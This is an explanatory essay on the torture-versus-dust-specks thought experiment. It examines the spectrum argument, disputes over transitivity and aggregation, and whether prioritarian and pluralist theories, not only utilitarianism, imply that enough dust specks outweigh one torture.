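# Torture, dust specks and utilitarianism: who must accept that many small harms outweigh a great one

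## The dust-speck case and the two claims about utilitarianism

Torture versus dust specks is a thought experiment in moral philosophy that compares one person being tortured for fifty years with an enormous number of people each getting a speck of dust in one eye and blinking it away. The puzzle is whether the specks, if there are enough of them, could be worse than the torture. Philosophers have argued for decades over closely related cases, most often one person's death set against a great many mild headaches. Outside philosophy departments, people mostly know the thought experiment as an objection to utilitarianism, roughly the theory that one ought always to promote the sum of everyone's well-being. They suppose that a utilitarian has to say the specks could be worse, that only a utilitarian would say so, and that anyone appalled by this answer can avoid it by rejecting utilitarianism.

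### Yudkowsky's case

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the case its usual form in *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, published on 30 October 2007 (*[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*). He chose years of torture as one of the worst things that can realistically happen to somebody today. He chose a dust speck in the eye as the least bad thing that is still bad. The speck irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to be noticed. He set the number of people at 3^^^3.

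The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s 7,625,597,484,987 levels high in which each 3 is the exponent of the one below it. Yudkowsky describes calculating it step by step, starting with 1, raising 3 to that power, and then raising 3 to the power of each result until this has been done 7,625,597,484,987 times. The first three steps give 3, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The fourth gives a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, though by Yudkowsky's reckoning one could still write it out in ordinary digits on a hundred square kilometres of paper.

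That many people would not fit into the observable universe. When a reader asked whether he might have got the arithmetic wrong, Yudkowsky said he had wanted a number so large that no one would have to do the calculation.

The case has two stipulations. First, the specks have no further effects, such as making a driver swerve or a surgeon's hand slip. Without this stipulation, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a fatal accident would lead to more deaths among 3^^^3 people than anyone could count, and the comparison would be between one torture and all those deaths. Second, each speck lands in a different person's eye. A million specks in the same eye might well be agony, but here each person feels no more than a blink's worth of discomfort, and nobody experiences the total.

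Yudkowsky then asked his readers which of the two they would prefer, given that neither would happen to them. He wrote that he thought the answer was obvious, but didn't say what it was, to avoid influencing the replies. Many readers thought the specks were obviously preferable, but the economist Robin Hanson thought the torture was, and Yudkowsky eventually said he agreed with Hanson.

The outweighing claim is that some finite number of dust specks, each in a different person's eye, is worse than one person's torture. It is weaker than Yudkowsky's answer because it does not depend on the number being 3^^^3. Someone who thinks 3^^^3 is too small, but that a larger number would be enough, also accepts the claim. To reject it is to hold that the torture is at least as bad as the specks, no matter how many people get one.

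### The exchange of March 2026

In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, published on 20 March 2026, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein defended the outweighing claim under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He later explained that by "infinite" he meant a finite number that was big enough. He was responding to a passage by Émile Torres, a critic of Yudkowsky, who had presented the preference for torture as moral arithmetic to which most philosophers would vehemently object. Adelstein thought this was misleading, because Yudkowsky had given reasons and because every way out of the puzzle has some strange result.

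He offered five arguments. One moves from torture to specks through a long series of tiny steps, another starts from small risks of torture, and a third starts from what infinitely many mild pains would amount to. The fourth concerns how far to trust intuitions about huge numbers, and the fifth concerns how far to trust an intuition about a single case when it conflicts with a general principle.

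A reader with the username Neo commented that they had always found the argument fanatical, and Bentham's Bulldog reproduced the comment two days later in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*. Neo likes cute dogs and would rather have more of them than fill the same space with cells that generate pleasure more efficiently, regardless of which option utilitarianism favors. "Must we all accept utilitarianism until we bite the bullet on claims like this?" Neo asked, and answered that doing so would deny one's identity and complex preferences.

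Bentham's Bulldog replied that Neo had attacked an argument he never made. That argument would start from the premise that utilitarianism is true, add that utilitarianism implies some number of specks is worse than a torture, and conclude that some number is. He agreed that it would not persuade anyone who wasn't already a utilitarian. He said his own five arguments rest on modest premises that non-utilitarians accept in other contexts. He added in brackets that utilitarians can consistently think a torture is worse than any number of specks.

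Neo's misreading is understandable. The first article had the subtitle "The utilitarians were right!" and ended with the thought that a case meant to embarrass utilitarians had turned out in their favour. But it also called the case a puzzle for everyone and mentioned philosophers with no utilitarian sympathies who accept the outweighing claim.

Two claims about utilitarianism are easily confused here. One is that anyone who accepts the outweighing claim must be a utilitarian. The other is the converse, that every utilitarian must accept the outweighing claim. The second could be true and the first false, just as everyone who lives in Paris lives in France but many people in France live elsewhere. In that case, rejecting utilitarianism would not be enough to avoid the outweighing claim.

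A critic who uses the dust-speck case to argue against utilitarianism needs the claim that utilitarians must accept the conclusion. If they must, and the conclusion is false, then utilitarianism is false. This argument doesn't show whether people who are not utilitarians can avoid the conclusion. Neo, who hopes to avoid it by not being a utilitarian, needs the claim that only utilitarians accept it, or at least that nothing outside utilitarianism leads to it.

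So each claim needs its own test. The claim that only utilitarians accept the conclusion would be false if some coherent, non-utilitarian moral view also implied that enough specks are worse than the torture. The case against it would be stronger if most people, whatever their moral theory, accepted the premises that lead to the conclusion. The claim that all utilitarians must accept the conclusion would be false if a theory could keep every part of utilitarianism and still rank the torture as worse than any number of specks. Both tests require knowing what the parts of utilitarianism are.

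### The five parts of utilitarianism

Lists of utilitarianism's parts vary a little. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, lists four elements that all utilitarian theories share and treats a fifth, maximisation, as the most common way to complete them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* counts maximisation among the features of the classical theory. The usual five are consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality, summation and maximisation.

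Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its outcome. A consequentialist will usually oppose breaking a promise because doing so usually makes things worse, not because it is wrong in itself. In the dust-speck case, a consequentialist gives no independent weight to the fact that choosing the torture might mean torturing someone.

Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Beauty, equality and unspoilt forests count only so far as they make somebody's life go better. Welfarists need not think that well-being consists of pleasure. That further view is hedonism, which the classical utilitarians held and many later ones reject in favour of satisfied desires or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. The example of Neo's pleasure-generating cells is an objection to hedonism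 at least as much as to the rest of the theory.

Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being is worth the same no matter whose it is. Even if the person tortured is the chooser's sister, her well-being counts no more than the same amount of well-being for any of the 3^^^3 strangers.

Summation is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it. *Types of Utilitarianism* calls this "aggregationism" and gives the example that improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. According to the chapter, utilitarians believe that at some number of mild headaches, perhaps an extremely high one, preventing the headaches is better than saving a life. That is hard to reconcile with Bentham's Bulldog's parenthetical remark, although both sources are sympathetic to utilitarianism. They disagree over how much summation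 requires, and in particular whether the things summed have to behave like ordinary numbers.

Finally, maximisation is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome and that every other act is wrong. Some utilitarians reject this view, including satisficing utilitarians, who require only an outcome that is good enough, and scalar utilitarians, who rank acts as better or worse without a sharp line between right and wrong. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes the scalar view as more popular among leading utilitarians today. A scalar utilitarian could think that the specks are worse than the torture, and that there is more reason to prevent them, without calling either choice forbidden.

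### Aggregation, and the step from worse to wrong

Summation is one form of aggregation, which means combining harms or benefits to different people so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. In *Partial Aggregation*, the outline of an academic workshop, Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé (2025) note that many people think we ought to save a large number of people from full-body paralysis rather than save one person's life. No single paralysis is as bad as the death, so this judgment must depend partly on the number of people. Many of the same people think it would be wrong to prevent countless headaches instead of saving the life. Someone can therefore aggregate in one case and refuse to in another, so rejecting the outweighing claim does not mean rejecting aggregation altogether.

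The crudest way to aggregate harms is to put them all on one scale and add. One of Yudkowsky's readers did this in a comment headed *How bad is the torture option?*, assuming that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain nearly sixteen billion such moments. (The comment has one and a half billion, apparently because the commenter counted seconds and forgot to multiply by ten.) The torture is then as bad as about eight quadrillion specks, or a million for each person now alive, which is far fewer than 3^^^3. Both inputs are guesses, as the commenter more or less admitted. Adding harms in this way also requires assuming that a moment of torture is as bad as some definite number of specks.

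A second distinction is between axiological claims, about which outcomes are better or worse, and deontic claims, about which acts are permitted or required. In *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher (2014) applies this distinction to aggregation. He grants for the sake of argument that enough small benefits can always add up to a better outcome than one large benefit, but argues that one may still be required to save a life rather than relieve many people's headaches. These positions are consistent if one denies that the better outcome always determines what one should do.

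Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, illustrates the two kinds of claim. "Preventing the many headaches maximises overall welfare" is axiological, while "We should therefore prevent the headaches and let the one person die" is deontic. Moving from the first claim to the second is a substantive step, which consequentialism and maximisation together permit. Zhang, who thinks that acts must be justifiable to each person individually, wants to block it.

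The outweighing claim is axiological, meaning that it ranks outcomes as better or worse. It doesn't tell anyone to torture, and a person could accept it while holding that torture is forbidden whatever the alternative. People discussing the case constantly blur this distinction, and they began doing so early. Yudkowsky asked which of two things his readers would prefer to happen. In the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the reader must instead choose between torturing someone and putting dust into people's eyes. Some of the horror that people feel at accepting the outweighing claim may well be horror at the thought of torturing someone themselves.

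Kelleher also reports that most consequentialists accept that small benefits to enough people can outweigh any large benefit to a few, while most non-consequentialists do not. This partly explains why people think of the outweighing claim as a utilitarian one. But it shows only who accepts the claim, not who is committed to accepting it.

The last term, "bite the bullet", is Neo's and means to accept a counterintuitive implication of a view instead of giving up the view. Nesov and PeerInfinity, in *Bite The Bullet*, define it similarly, as accepting the consequences of a hard choice or the unintuitive conclusions of formal reasoning. Non-utilitarians do this too. Herok (2023), in *Biting the bullet*, lists many philosophers who argued for outlandish conclusions, including Kant, who held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Kant kept his strict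 ban on lying instead of taking the example as evidence against it.

Anyone who accepts an unwelcome conclusion does so to keep some other view. Neo took that view to be utilitarianism. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the same conclusion, but he says that rejecting it would mean giving up one of a few premises, and the best known of his five arguments uses only two.

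## The step-by-step argument that many dust specks are worse than one torture

Bentham's Bulldog gives five arguments. Philosophers call the best known one the spectrum argument because it runs through a range of pains from the worst to the mildest. The first of its two premises, Replacement, is that making a harm very slightly milder while inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse. The second, Transitivity, is that if one situation is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.

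The argument starts with one person being tortured. By Replacement, it would be worse if a great many people each suffered a very slightly milder torture. It would be worse still if the tortures were slightly milder again and the number of victims were multiplied again. By Transitivity, this third situation is also worse than the first. Repeating these steps eventually leads to a situation in which a colossal number of people each suffer no more than a dust speck. This situation is also worse than the single torture by Transitivity, so the outweighing claim follows.

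In an example from Bentham's Bulldog, sitting in water at 200 degrees (he must mean Fahrenheit) is torture, while at 100 degrees it is only mildly uncomfortable. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse than one person at 200, and ten thousand at 199.98 would be worse still. Getting down to 100 degrees in steps of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps. If the number of victims grows a hundredfold each time, the last group contains 100^10,000 people, or 10^20,000.

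That is a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros, but it is tiny beside 3^^^3. A tower of only four 3s already gives a number with more than three and a half trillion digits, and the tower for 3^^^3 has trillions of 3s. A reader who doubts that a hundredfold increase in victims makes up for the drop in temperature can choose a much larger multiplier. Even multiplying the victims at every step by a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10^100, gives a smaller number than a tower of five 3s. The example ends with an uncomfortable bath, which is still worse than a speck in the eye, but more steps of the same sort, some of them shortening the bath, would reach a harm as small as the speck.

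### The chain from death to headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, had built a similar chain out of ordinary misfortunes. He was addressing consequentialists who hoped to say that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He argued that it is very hard to believe that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of mild headaches, so enough headaches are worse than a sprain. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle, and so on through graver injuries until enough terrible mutilations are worse than a death. By transitivity, enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

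The chain would break if some misfortune were so bad that a single case of it was worse than any number of cases of the next-worst misfortune. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate, since it takes away everything a person has and is going to have. But someone who puts the break there has to think that one person's death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who seriously considers this believes it, and he finds a break at a lesser misfortune even less plausible. He aims only to show what accepting the break commits a person to, not to refute someone who sincerely accepts it.

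Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, accepts a dividing line between harms and argues that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. He draws the line at harms that thwart one of the major projects a person has built their life around, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player. On his view, death and constant migraines do this, but mild headaches don't.

Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, replies with the case of Bob, who wants to be a trombonist but would get dreadful headaches from the noise, so he would have to settle for the flute, his second choice. Schönherr compares this with everyone on Earth getting headaches that stop just short of upsetting their most serious plans. By Dorsey's standard Bob's disappointment is worse, and Schönherr thinks it plainly isn't. Dorsey could raise the threshold so that only the loss of all one's projects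 counts. But then one person losing every project would be worse than billions of people each losing all but one. Schönherr also points out that projects themselves form a chain, from those people care about most to those they hardly care about, so the original problem comes back.

These examples make a break between neighbouring harms look arbitrary wherever it falls. But Norcross and Schönherr look for one misfortune that is worse than any number of the next, and the chain can break even if there isn't one. *On Millian Discontinuities* explains that if the badness of a group of harms need not be the sum of what each is worth on its own, a harm at one end of a series can be worse than any number of those at the other end, even though this is not true of any two neighbours. Perhaps enough broken legs are worse than one mutilation, but no number of broken legs is worse than a million mutilations.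 The chain could then break between mutilations and broken legs, because it has a great many mutilations by that point.

Someone who uses this loophole still rejects Replacement, which applies however many people are already suffering. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, suggests challenging them with pains that vary in length. A long pain is replaced with a much longer, slightly milder one, a hundredth at a time. Each exchange looks like a change for the worse, and after a hundred of them none of the original pain is left. Someone who resists the conclusion has to say that the amount of milder pain already there keeps one of these exchanges from being a change for the worse, even though it is just like the others.

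### What the argument does not assume

Many replies to Bentham's Bulldog accused him of treating suffering as arithmetic. One reader, Nathan Worsley, thought the whole article depended on the idea that two units of suffering plus two more make four. That complaint would be fair against someone who calculated how many specks equal one moment of torture and then multiplied, but the spectrum argument uses no such figure. It requires only that one harm can be slightly milder than another and that one situation can be worse than another, just as people can be lined up by height without a tape measure.

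The steps in the hot-water example are changes in water temperature, so the argument doesn't require anyone to measure pain. In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with people lying under a crushing weight that gets lighter by a ten-thousandth of a gram at each step. Another reader objected that cooling the water slightly might not reduce anyone's suffering. If so, that step is easier to accept, because far more people then suffer, each just as badly.

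The argument does not depend on hedonism either. Norcross's chain begins with a death, which need not involve any pain, and somebody who cares about friendship or dignity could build a chain from injuries to those. Units of harm also need not count equally. One could give a severe pain far more weight than its intensity suggests, provided that a large enough increase in victims still made up for each slight reduction in pain. The argument does not assume a duty to maximise the good, and its conclusion is not about duties. Norcross did conclude that killing somebody to prevent enough headaches is permissible, but for that he also needed consequentialism.

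The argument does need a modest kind of aggregation, since the number of victims has to matter enough to offset a slight difference in severity. In *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, the philosopher Hon-Lam Li (2006) says it would beg the question to assume, as utilitarians do, that trivial harms to different people can add up to more than a life. But he grants that the argument by small steps doesn't start from that assumption, and he finds its steps highly plausible, though he rejects its conclusion.

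So anyone who replies that suffering does not add like numbers has not answered the argument unless they also identify a particular step at which vastly more people suffering almost as badly would not be worse. A commenter called Raph objected more subtly that Replacement presupposes the conclusion by assuming that all pains lie on a single axis, along which enough of any pain outweighs any other. Replacement and Transitivity together do have this consequence, but Replacement alone does not. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin accept a very similar principle and still think that the mild pains at the end of the chain are not worse than the torture.

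### Whether every step makes things worse

Avi Parrack, a colleague of Bentham's Bulldog, doubted Replacement because small changes in nature often have large effects. If a thimble holds one molecule of water, warming it imperceptibly and adding 100,000 times as many molecules leaves more water in it. The same happens the next time. But after enough repetitions the water boils away and the thimble is empty, even though every step seemed to add water.

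Bentham's Bulldog replied that he had never denied that small changes can have large effects. A slight rise in temperature can make water boil because it sets off a physical process. No such process makes one situation worse than another, so anyone who thinks that pain becomes vastly worse at a certain intensity is giving enormous importance to a minute difference.

That seems right about badness, but pain itself could have something like a boiling point. A commenter on the original article argued that it does, on the grounds that torture and dust specks activate different nerve fibres and different parts of the brain. If at some temperature a cooling of 0.01 degrees did turn agony into mild discomfort, the people in the cooler water would suffer a much milder harm. Replacement would then not apply to that step, and the argument would need another route from agony to discomfort. Temkin, in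 a passage that Norcross quotes, allows that such a route may have gaps between one pain and the next, as long as they are small enough for the milder pain to be worse when there is much more of it.

Such routes are easy to find. Schönherr's starts with a serious migraine seven days a week, then six, then five, and ends with a barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute and never returns. The evidence about nerve fibres shows the undisputed point that torture is very different from a dust speck, but it doesn't show that having a migraine six days a week is very different from having one every day.

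Raph proposed a more natural place for the break, the point at which a pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room may determine whether a pain is just bearable. On Raph's proposal, changing the light could then be worse than inflicting almost the same pain on a googolplex times as many people.

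He also has an argument that varies both the duration and the intensity of pains. Suppose someone puts the break at a certain intensity, so that one ten-minute pain of that intensity is worse than any number of slightly less intense ten-minute pains. If the pain is shortened by one second but inflicted at the same intensity on 100,000 times as many people, the result is surely worse. After 599 such steps, 10^2,995 people each have a one-second pain. It would surely be worse still if each of them instead had a slightly less intense pain for ten minutes. By Transitivity, some number of the less intense ten-minute pains is therefore worse than the original one, which contradicts the supposed break.

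Anyone who wants to keep the break between agony and discomfort has to reject a step. They must hold either that shortening a pain by a second but giving it to 100,000 times as many people can fail to make things worse, or that a pain that lasts 600 times as long can fail to be worse because it is imperceptibly less intense. Both claims are harder to believe than the break seemed at first. However, the argument relies on Transitivity, so it has no force against anyone who rejects that principle.

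### Steps that never reach the bottom

Some philosophers have found a logical gap in loosely worded versions of the argument. Suppose the water cools by 25 degrees at the first step, by 12.5 at the next, and by half the previous amount at each step after that. It never gets down to 150 degrees. Likewise, a series of situations could get worse forever, with milder pains each time, without the pain ever becoming as mild as a dust speck. In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, a criticism of Rachels and Temkin, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) compare this to the ancient puzzle in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he always has some ground left to make up.

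John Broome made a similar criticism of Dorsey in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010). Dorsey thought the argument was valid and that he therefore had to reject the premise that for every harm there is a lesser harm that would be worse if enough people suffered it. Broome pointed out that one could keep that premise and still deny the conclusion, because the lesser harms might approach a limit somewhere above a headache.

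Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, shows that the gap comes from an ambiguity. The claim could be that for every pain there is some small reduction in intensity that a large enough increase in duration would outweigh, which allows the reductions to shrink towards nothing. Or it could be that there is some small reduction, the same for every pain, that a large enough increase in duration would always outweigh. On this stronger reading the series has to reach the bottom, just as 10,000 steps of 0.01 degrees add up to 100 degrees. Carlson's other remedy is to add that people can distinguish only finitely many levels of pain, so a series of noticeable reductions must end. Schönherr accepts Broome's point and repairs the argument by writing out a finite chain.

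Replacement therefore has to cover steps of some fixed size, as it does in the hot-water example. Carlson thinks this stronger premise is as plausible as the weaker one. Broome (2025) disagrees in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*. He argues that the two premises differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", and that we can't expect to notice this difference by intuition. People who find the stronger premise attractive may be responding to the weaker one. He thinks they should stop finding it attractive once they see that a limit is possible.

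Broome's article is about a different question, whether a huge population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. His doubts rest partly on the fact that many people think adding happy people to the world is neutral. This doesn't apply to the dust specks, because hardly anybody thinks torturing additional people is neutral. His point about word order does apply, but anyone who uses it to resist the outweighing claim has to say that at some bath temperature, perhaps near 150 degrees, no increase in the number of victims could make up for cooling the water by 0.01 degrees. Broome is comfortable with that sort of result, and he adds that the limit may differ for different starting points, so no particular level need be special. His objection is to the proof, and Schönherr lists him among the philosophers who think that enough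 headaches can in fact outweigh a life.

### Whether "worse than" is transitive

The other way to resist the argument is to accept every step but deny that together they imply the conclusion. Rachels (1998) describes a series of experiences beginning with one year of agony. Next come 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on until the twenty-sixth experience, which is 10^50 years of mild pain. Rachels thinks that each experience is worse than the one before, but that the first is still worse than the last. Temkin's similar series starts with two years of torture and doubles the duration each time until the pain is only that of a hangnail. Both series put all the pain into a single life, so they don't raise the question of whether harms to different people can be added together.

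Their explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Neighbouring pains are of the same kind, so how long they last can settle which is worse. Agony and a hangnail are so far apart in intensity that they differ in kind, so duration no longer settles which is worse. Rachels concludes that Transitivity is false. Temkin is less sure, and according to Pummer, he finds Transitivity as compelling as the claims it conflicts with and is unwilling to give up any of them.

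Norcross replies that the judgement about the two ends of the series is the weak point. If Temkin's sequence has twenty-five lives, the final hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, and Norcross doubts that anyone can imagine this well enough to judge it. He also attacks Temkin's account of why no hangnail could be as bad as the torture. Temkin had suggested a scale on which two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail could never score above 1, however long it lasted. But if each life in the series is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so the last one can't be below 1.

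Another of Norcross's arguments compares the lives of two people, Lisa and Bart. Lisa has two years of torture and 998 years of bliss. Bart has 100 years that are just as blissful except for a hangnail. Norcross supposes that these lives are equally good. He then gives Lisa 10,000 more years of bliss and Bart 10,900 more years with the hangnail, where the extra 900 years exactly make up for the hangnail. Now both lives last 11,000 years, and they differ only in that Bart has a hangnail throughout and Lisa has two years of torture. Since the original lives were equally good and so were the extensions, Norcross concludes that the full lives are equally good too, whereas Temkin has to say that Lisa's is worse.

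The example assumes that equally good parts make equally good wholes. That seems reasonable here, because the bliss is the same for both of them, but someone who rejects Transitivity will probably reject it too. Bentham's Bulldog shows why with a related principle, dominance: if A is better than B, and C is better than D, then A and C together are better than B and D together, as long as they don't affect one another. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, we can compare the pair A and B with the pair B and C in two ways. The first pair is better if we match A with B and B with C, but the second is better if we match A with C and B with B. Giving up Transitivity therefore means giving up dominance, which people use all the time.

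The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is another challenge to Transitivity. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up. So he always prefers to turn it up, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all ten million dollars to go back to 0. Quinn used the case to show that a person's preferences can be circular. Norcross considers whether it also shows that "better than" can be circular. It would if the man really were just as comfortable at each setting as at the one before.

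Norcross argues that some of the increases must affect the man even if he doesn't notice them, because he is not screaming at 0 and is screaming a great deal at 1,000. If he compared each setting with 0 and pressed a button marked "Yes" whenever they felt the same, there would also be a first setting at which he didn't press it. This helps Bentham's Bulldog too, since some of his steps involve differences that nobody would notice, and a difference in pain can be too small to notice without being zero.

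Li accepts the steps of the argument but blames Transitivity for a different reason. He imagines Mary, who is about to become blind and deaf and to lose her limbs and much of her mental capacity, a condition almost as bad as death. Li says that when we conclude we should save a hundred people like her rather than save one person from dying, we treat the two harms as equal and help the larger number. That is an approximation, and we can't keep repeating it, because the first and last harms in a series may be very unequal even if each is nearly equal to the next. This is a good reason to be wary of a long chain. But if a hundred cases like Mary's really are worse than one death, it doesn't matter that we used an approximation to find out. Li's worry is better taken as a doubt about whether all the steps are true.

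Someone whose preferences run in a circle can also lose money through a series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose that someone prefers one death to a million broken legs, and a million broken legs to ten billion headaches, but prefers ten billion headaches to one death. At first, the headaches are going to happen. The person pays a penny to have the broken legs happen instead, another penny to swap the broken legs for the death, and a third to swap the death for the headaches. They have paid three pennies to return to the original outcome, and they have the same reasons to make the trades again.

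Norcross gives a version without money. A three-car trolley is heading for a fork with three tracks. If the driver does nothing, one car will go down each track, and all three of these harms will happen. The driver can instead press one of three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down a different track, so that only one of the harms happens. Doing nothing is clearly the worst option. But each button is better than one of the others and worse than the other, so a driver who must do what is best has no permissible choice.

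The money pump argument is not decisive. Bentham's Bulldog admits that people could avoid being pumped by considering which trades they have already made or will be offered later, although he finds it odd that either should affect whether a trade is worth making. Pummer, who accepts Transitivity, thinks that arguments of this type fail. Losing money by acting on a ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is false. The stronger case for Transitivity is that it seems obvious and that rejecting it would require rejecting so much else. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives another example of this, using series made up of both good and bad experiences. He argues that anyone who rejects Transitivity because of arguments like Rachels's and Temkin's will have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good.

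### The same result without Transitivity

Pummer answers Rachels and Temkin differently, arguing that giving up Transitivity wouldn't help them much. His argument is about the intensity and duration of pain, but he says it applies equally to severity and numbers of people. Applied to people, it compares every group of victims with the original torture rather than with the previous group. Two tortures are worse than one. The argument assumes that whenever some number of people suffering at one level would be worse than the original torture, some much larger number suffering at the next level down would also be worse than it. Then some number of slightly milder tortures is worse than the original, and so is some number of tortures slightly milder than those. The same reasoning continues down to the specks without relying on Transitivity.

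Anyone who wants to stop this argument has to pick a level of pain. Enough people in pain just above that level would be worse than the torture, but no number of people in the barely milder pain just below it would be, even a googolplex times as many. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, because a very large moral difference depends on a very small difference in pain. The same oddity made Replacement hard to deny. He thinks it would be strange if extra victims could make up for a slight difference in pain when we compare two neighbouring groups with each other, but not when we compare each of them with the torture.

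Pummer acknowledges that this version has the form of a sorites, the type of paradox in which plucking one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet plucking them all does. There is even a sorites with two variables, in which the hair gets denser as it covers less of the head. By the end, the man has only a very thick ponytail growing from one square inch of his scalp, and the absurd conclusion is that he isn't bald. The argument about pain may go wrong in the same way, but nobody who understands the word "bald" would accept that conclusion, whereas many people who understand "worse" do accept that enough mild pains are worse than torture.

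He doesn't say that they are right to. He means to show only that the spectrum gives little reason to abandon Transitivity. Those who keep it must either reject one of the claims about small steps or accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture, and he calls each of these positions "dreadfully counterintuitive".

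## Non-utilitarian theories that accept the conclusion

The spectrum argument doesn't mention utilitarianism, but its premises might appeal only to people who are already utilitarians. One way to test this is to remove the parts of utilitarianism one at a time and see whether what remains still implies that enough specks are worse than the torture.

A theory can reject maximisation and still accept the conclusion, because maximisation concerns which acts are right, not which outcome is worse. Rejecting impartiality is almost as easy. If the torture victim is the chooser's sister, and the chooser gives her well-being a million times the weight of a stranger's, it takes a million times as many specks to outweigh the torture. That makes little difference when there are 3^^^3 of them. Rejecting summation, welfarism or consequentialism needs more care.

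### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians give up summation in its plain form. They think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, so relieving a given amount of pain does more good if the sufferer is miserable anyway than if the rest of her life is going splendidly. (The name comes from Larry Temkin, the critic of Transitivity.) Instead of adding up people's well-being directly, they convert each person's well-being, w, into a moral value, g(w), and add up those values:

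value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g is increasing, so more well-being is always better. It is also concave, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Utilitarians can use the same formula with g(w) = w.

Suppose everyone starts with a welfare of 100, the torture lowers one person's welfare to 0, and a speck lowers a person's welfare to 99.999. If we simply add up everyone's welfare, the torture reduces the total by 100 and each speck reduces it by 0.001, so more than 100,000 specks are worse than the torture.

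Now let g(w) = −exp(−0.1w), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This function is steep near 0 and almost flat near 100. A tiny gain counts for about 22,000 times as much if it goes to someone at 0 rather than someone at 100. The torture lowers the total by

g(100) − g(0) = 1 − exp(−10) ≈ 0.99995

and each speck lowers it by

g(100) − g(99.999) = exp(−9.9999) − exp(−10) ≈ 0.00000000454.

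Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 220 million specks. Giving priority to the worse off multiplies the number of specks needed by about 2,200, but the total is still smaller than the population of the United States.

A more extreme prioritarian could use g(w) = −exp(−w), which raises the number to about 2.7 × 10^46. That is far more people than have ever lived, but far fewer than 3^^^3. In general, let T be the moral value lost through the torture and s the value lost through one speck. If T is finite and s is greater than zero, any number of specks above T/s is worse than the torture.

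A prioritarian could avoid the conclusion by choosing a function that goes to minus infinity as w approaches 0, such as the natural logarithm. Taking someone all the way to 0 would then be worse than any number of specks. But about 1.15 million specks would still outweigh a torture that left its victim at 0.001, and it is hard to believe that the last thousandth of a unit matters that much.

Giving priority to the worse off doesn't always raise the number of specks needed to outweigh the torture, either. If the specks land on people who are already at 10, about 27,000 specks are worse than the torture under the original function, far fewer than a utilitarian would require. This argument doesn't cover rules that weight people by their rank or always put the worst-off person first, because those rules don't give each person's loss a fixed value of its own.

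Prioritarianism may be too close to utilitarianism to count as an alternative. In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) speaks of a version of utilitarianism that aggregates but gives priority to the worse off. If prioritarianism is a form of utilitarianism, the calculation shows only that utilitarians can care about how well-being is distributed and still accept the outweighing claim. A better test is a theory that no one would call utilitarian.

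### Values besides well-being

Pluralists about value reject welfarism. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, for example, thought that virtue and knowledge, as well as pleasure, were good in themselves. Other pluralists add justice or beauty. Pluralists can think that a world of contented but ignorant people is worse than one where people are slightly less contented but understand much more.

None of this makes pains harder to compare with one another. A pluralist who says that knowledge matters as well as pain still needs a view on whether two headaches are worse than one, and whether a thousand migraines are worse than one slightly more severe migraine. Since the specks have no further effects, they don't destroy any knowledge or beauty that could change the comparison.

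The torture is different, because torturing someone is normally an injustice as well as a cause of pain. Suppose a pluralist thinks that the injustice is ten times as bad as the pain. On the scale used above, the torture would then count as 1,100 units of harm instead of 100, and outweighing it would take more than 1.1 million specks instead of more than 100,000. To avoid the outweighing claim, the pluralist would have to give the injustice lexical priority, meaning that no amount of mild pain could outweigh it. Some pluralists do rank values this way. Ross himself thought it likely that no amount of pleasure was equal in value to any amount of virtue. But a pluralist doesn't have to rank values this way, and Ross's ranking of virtue above pleasure doesn't settle how to compare one pain with another.

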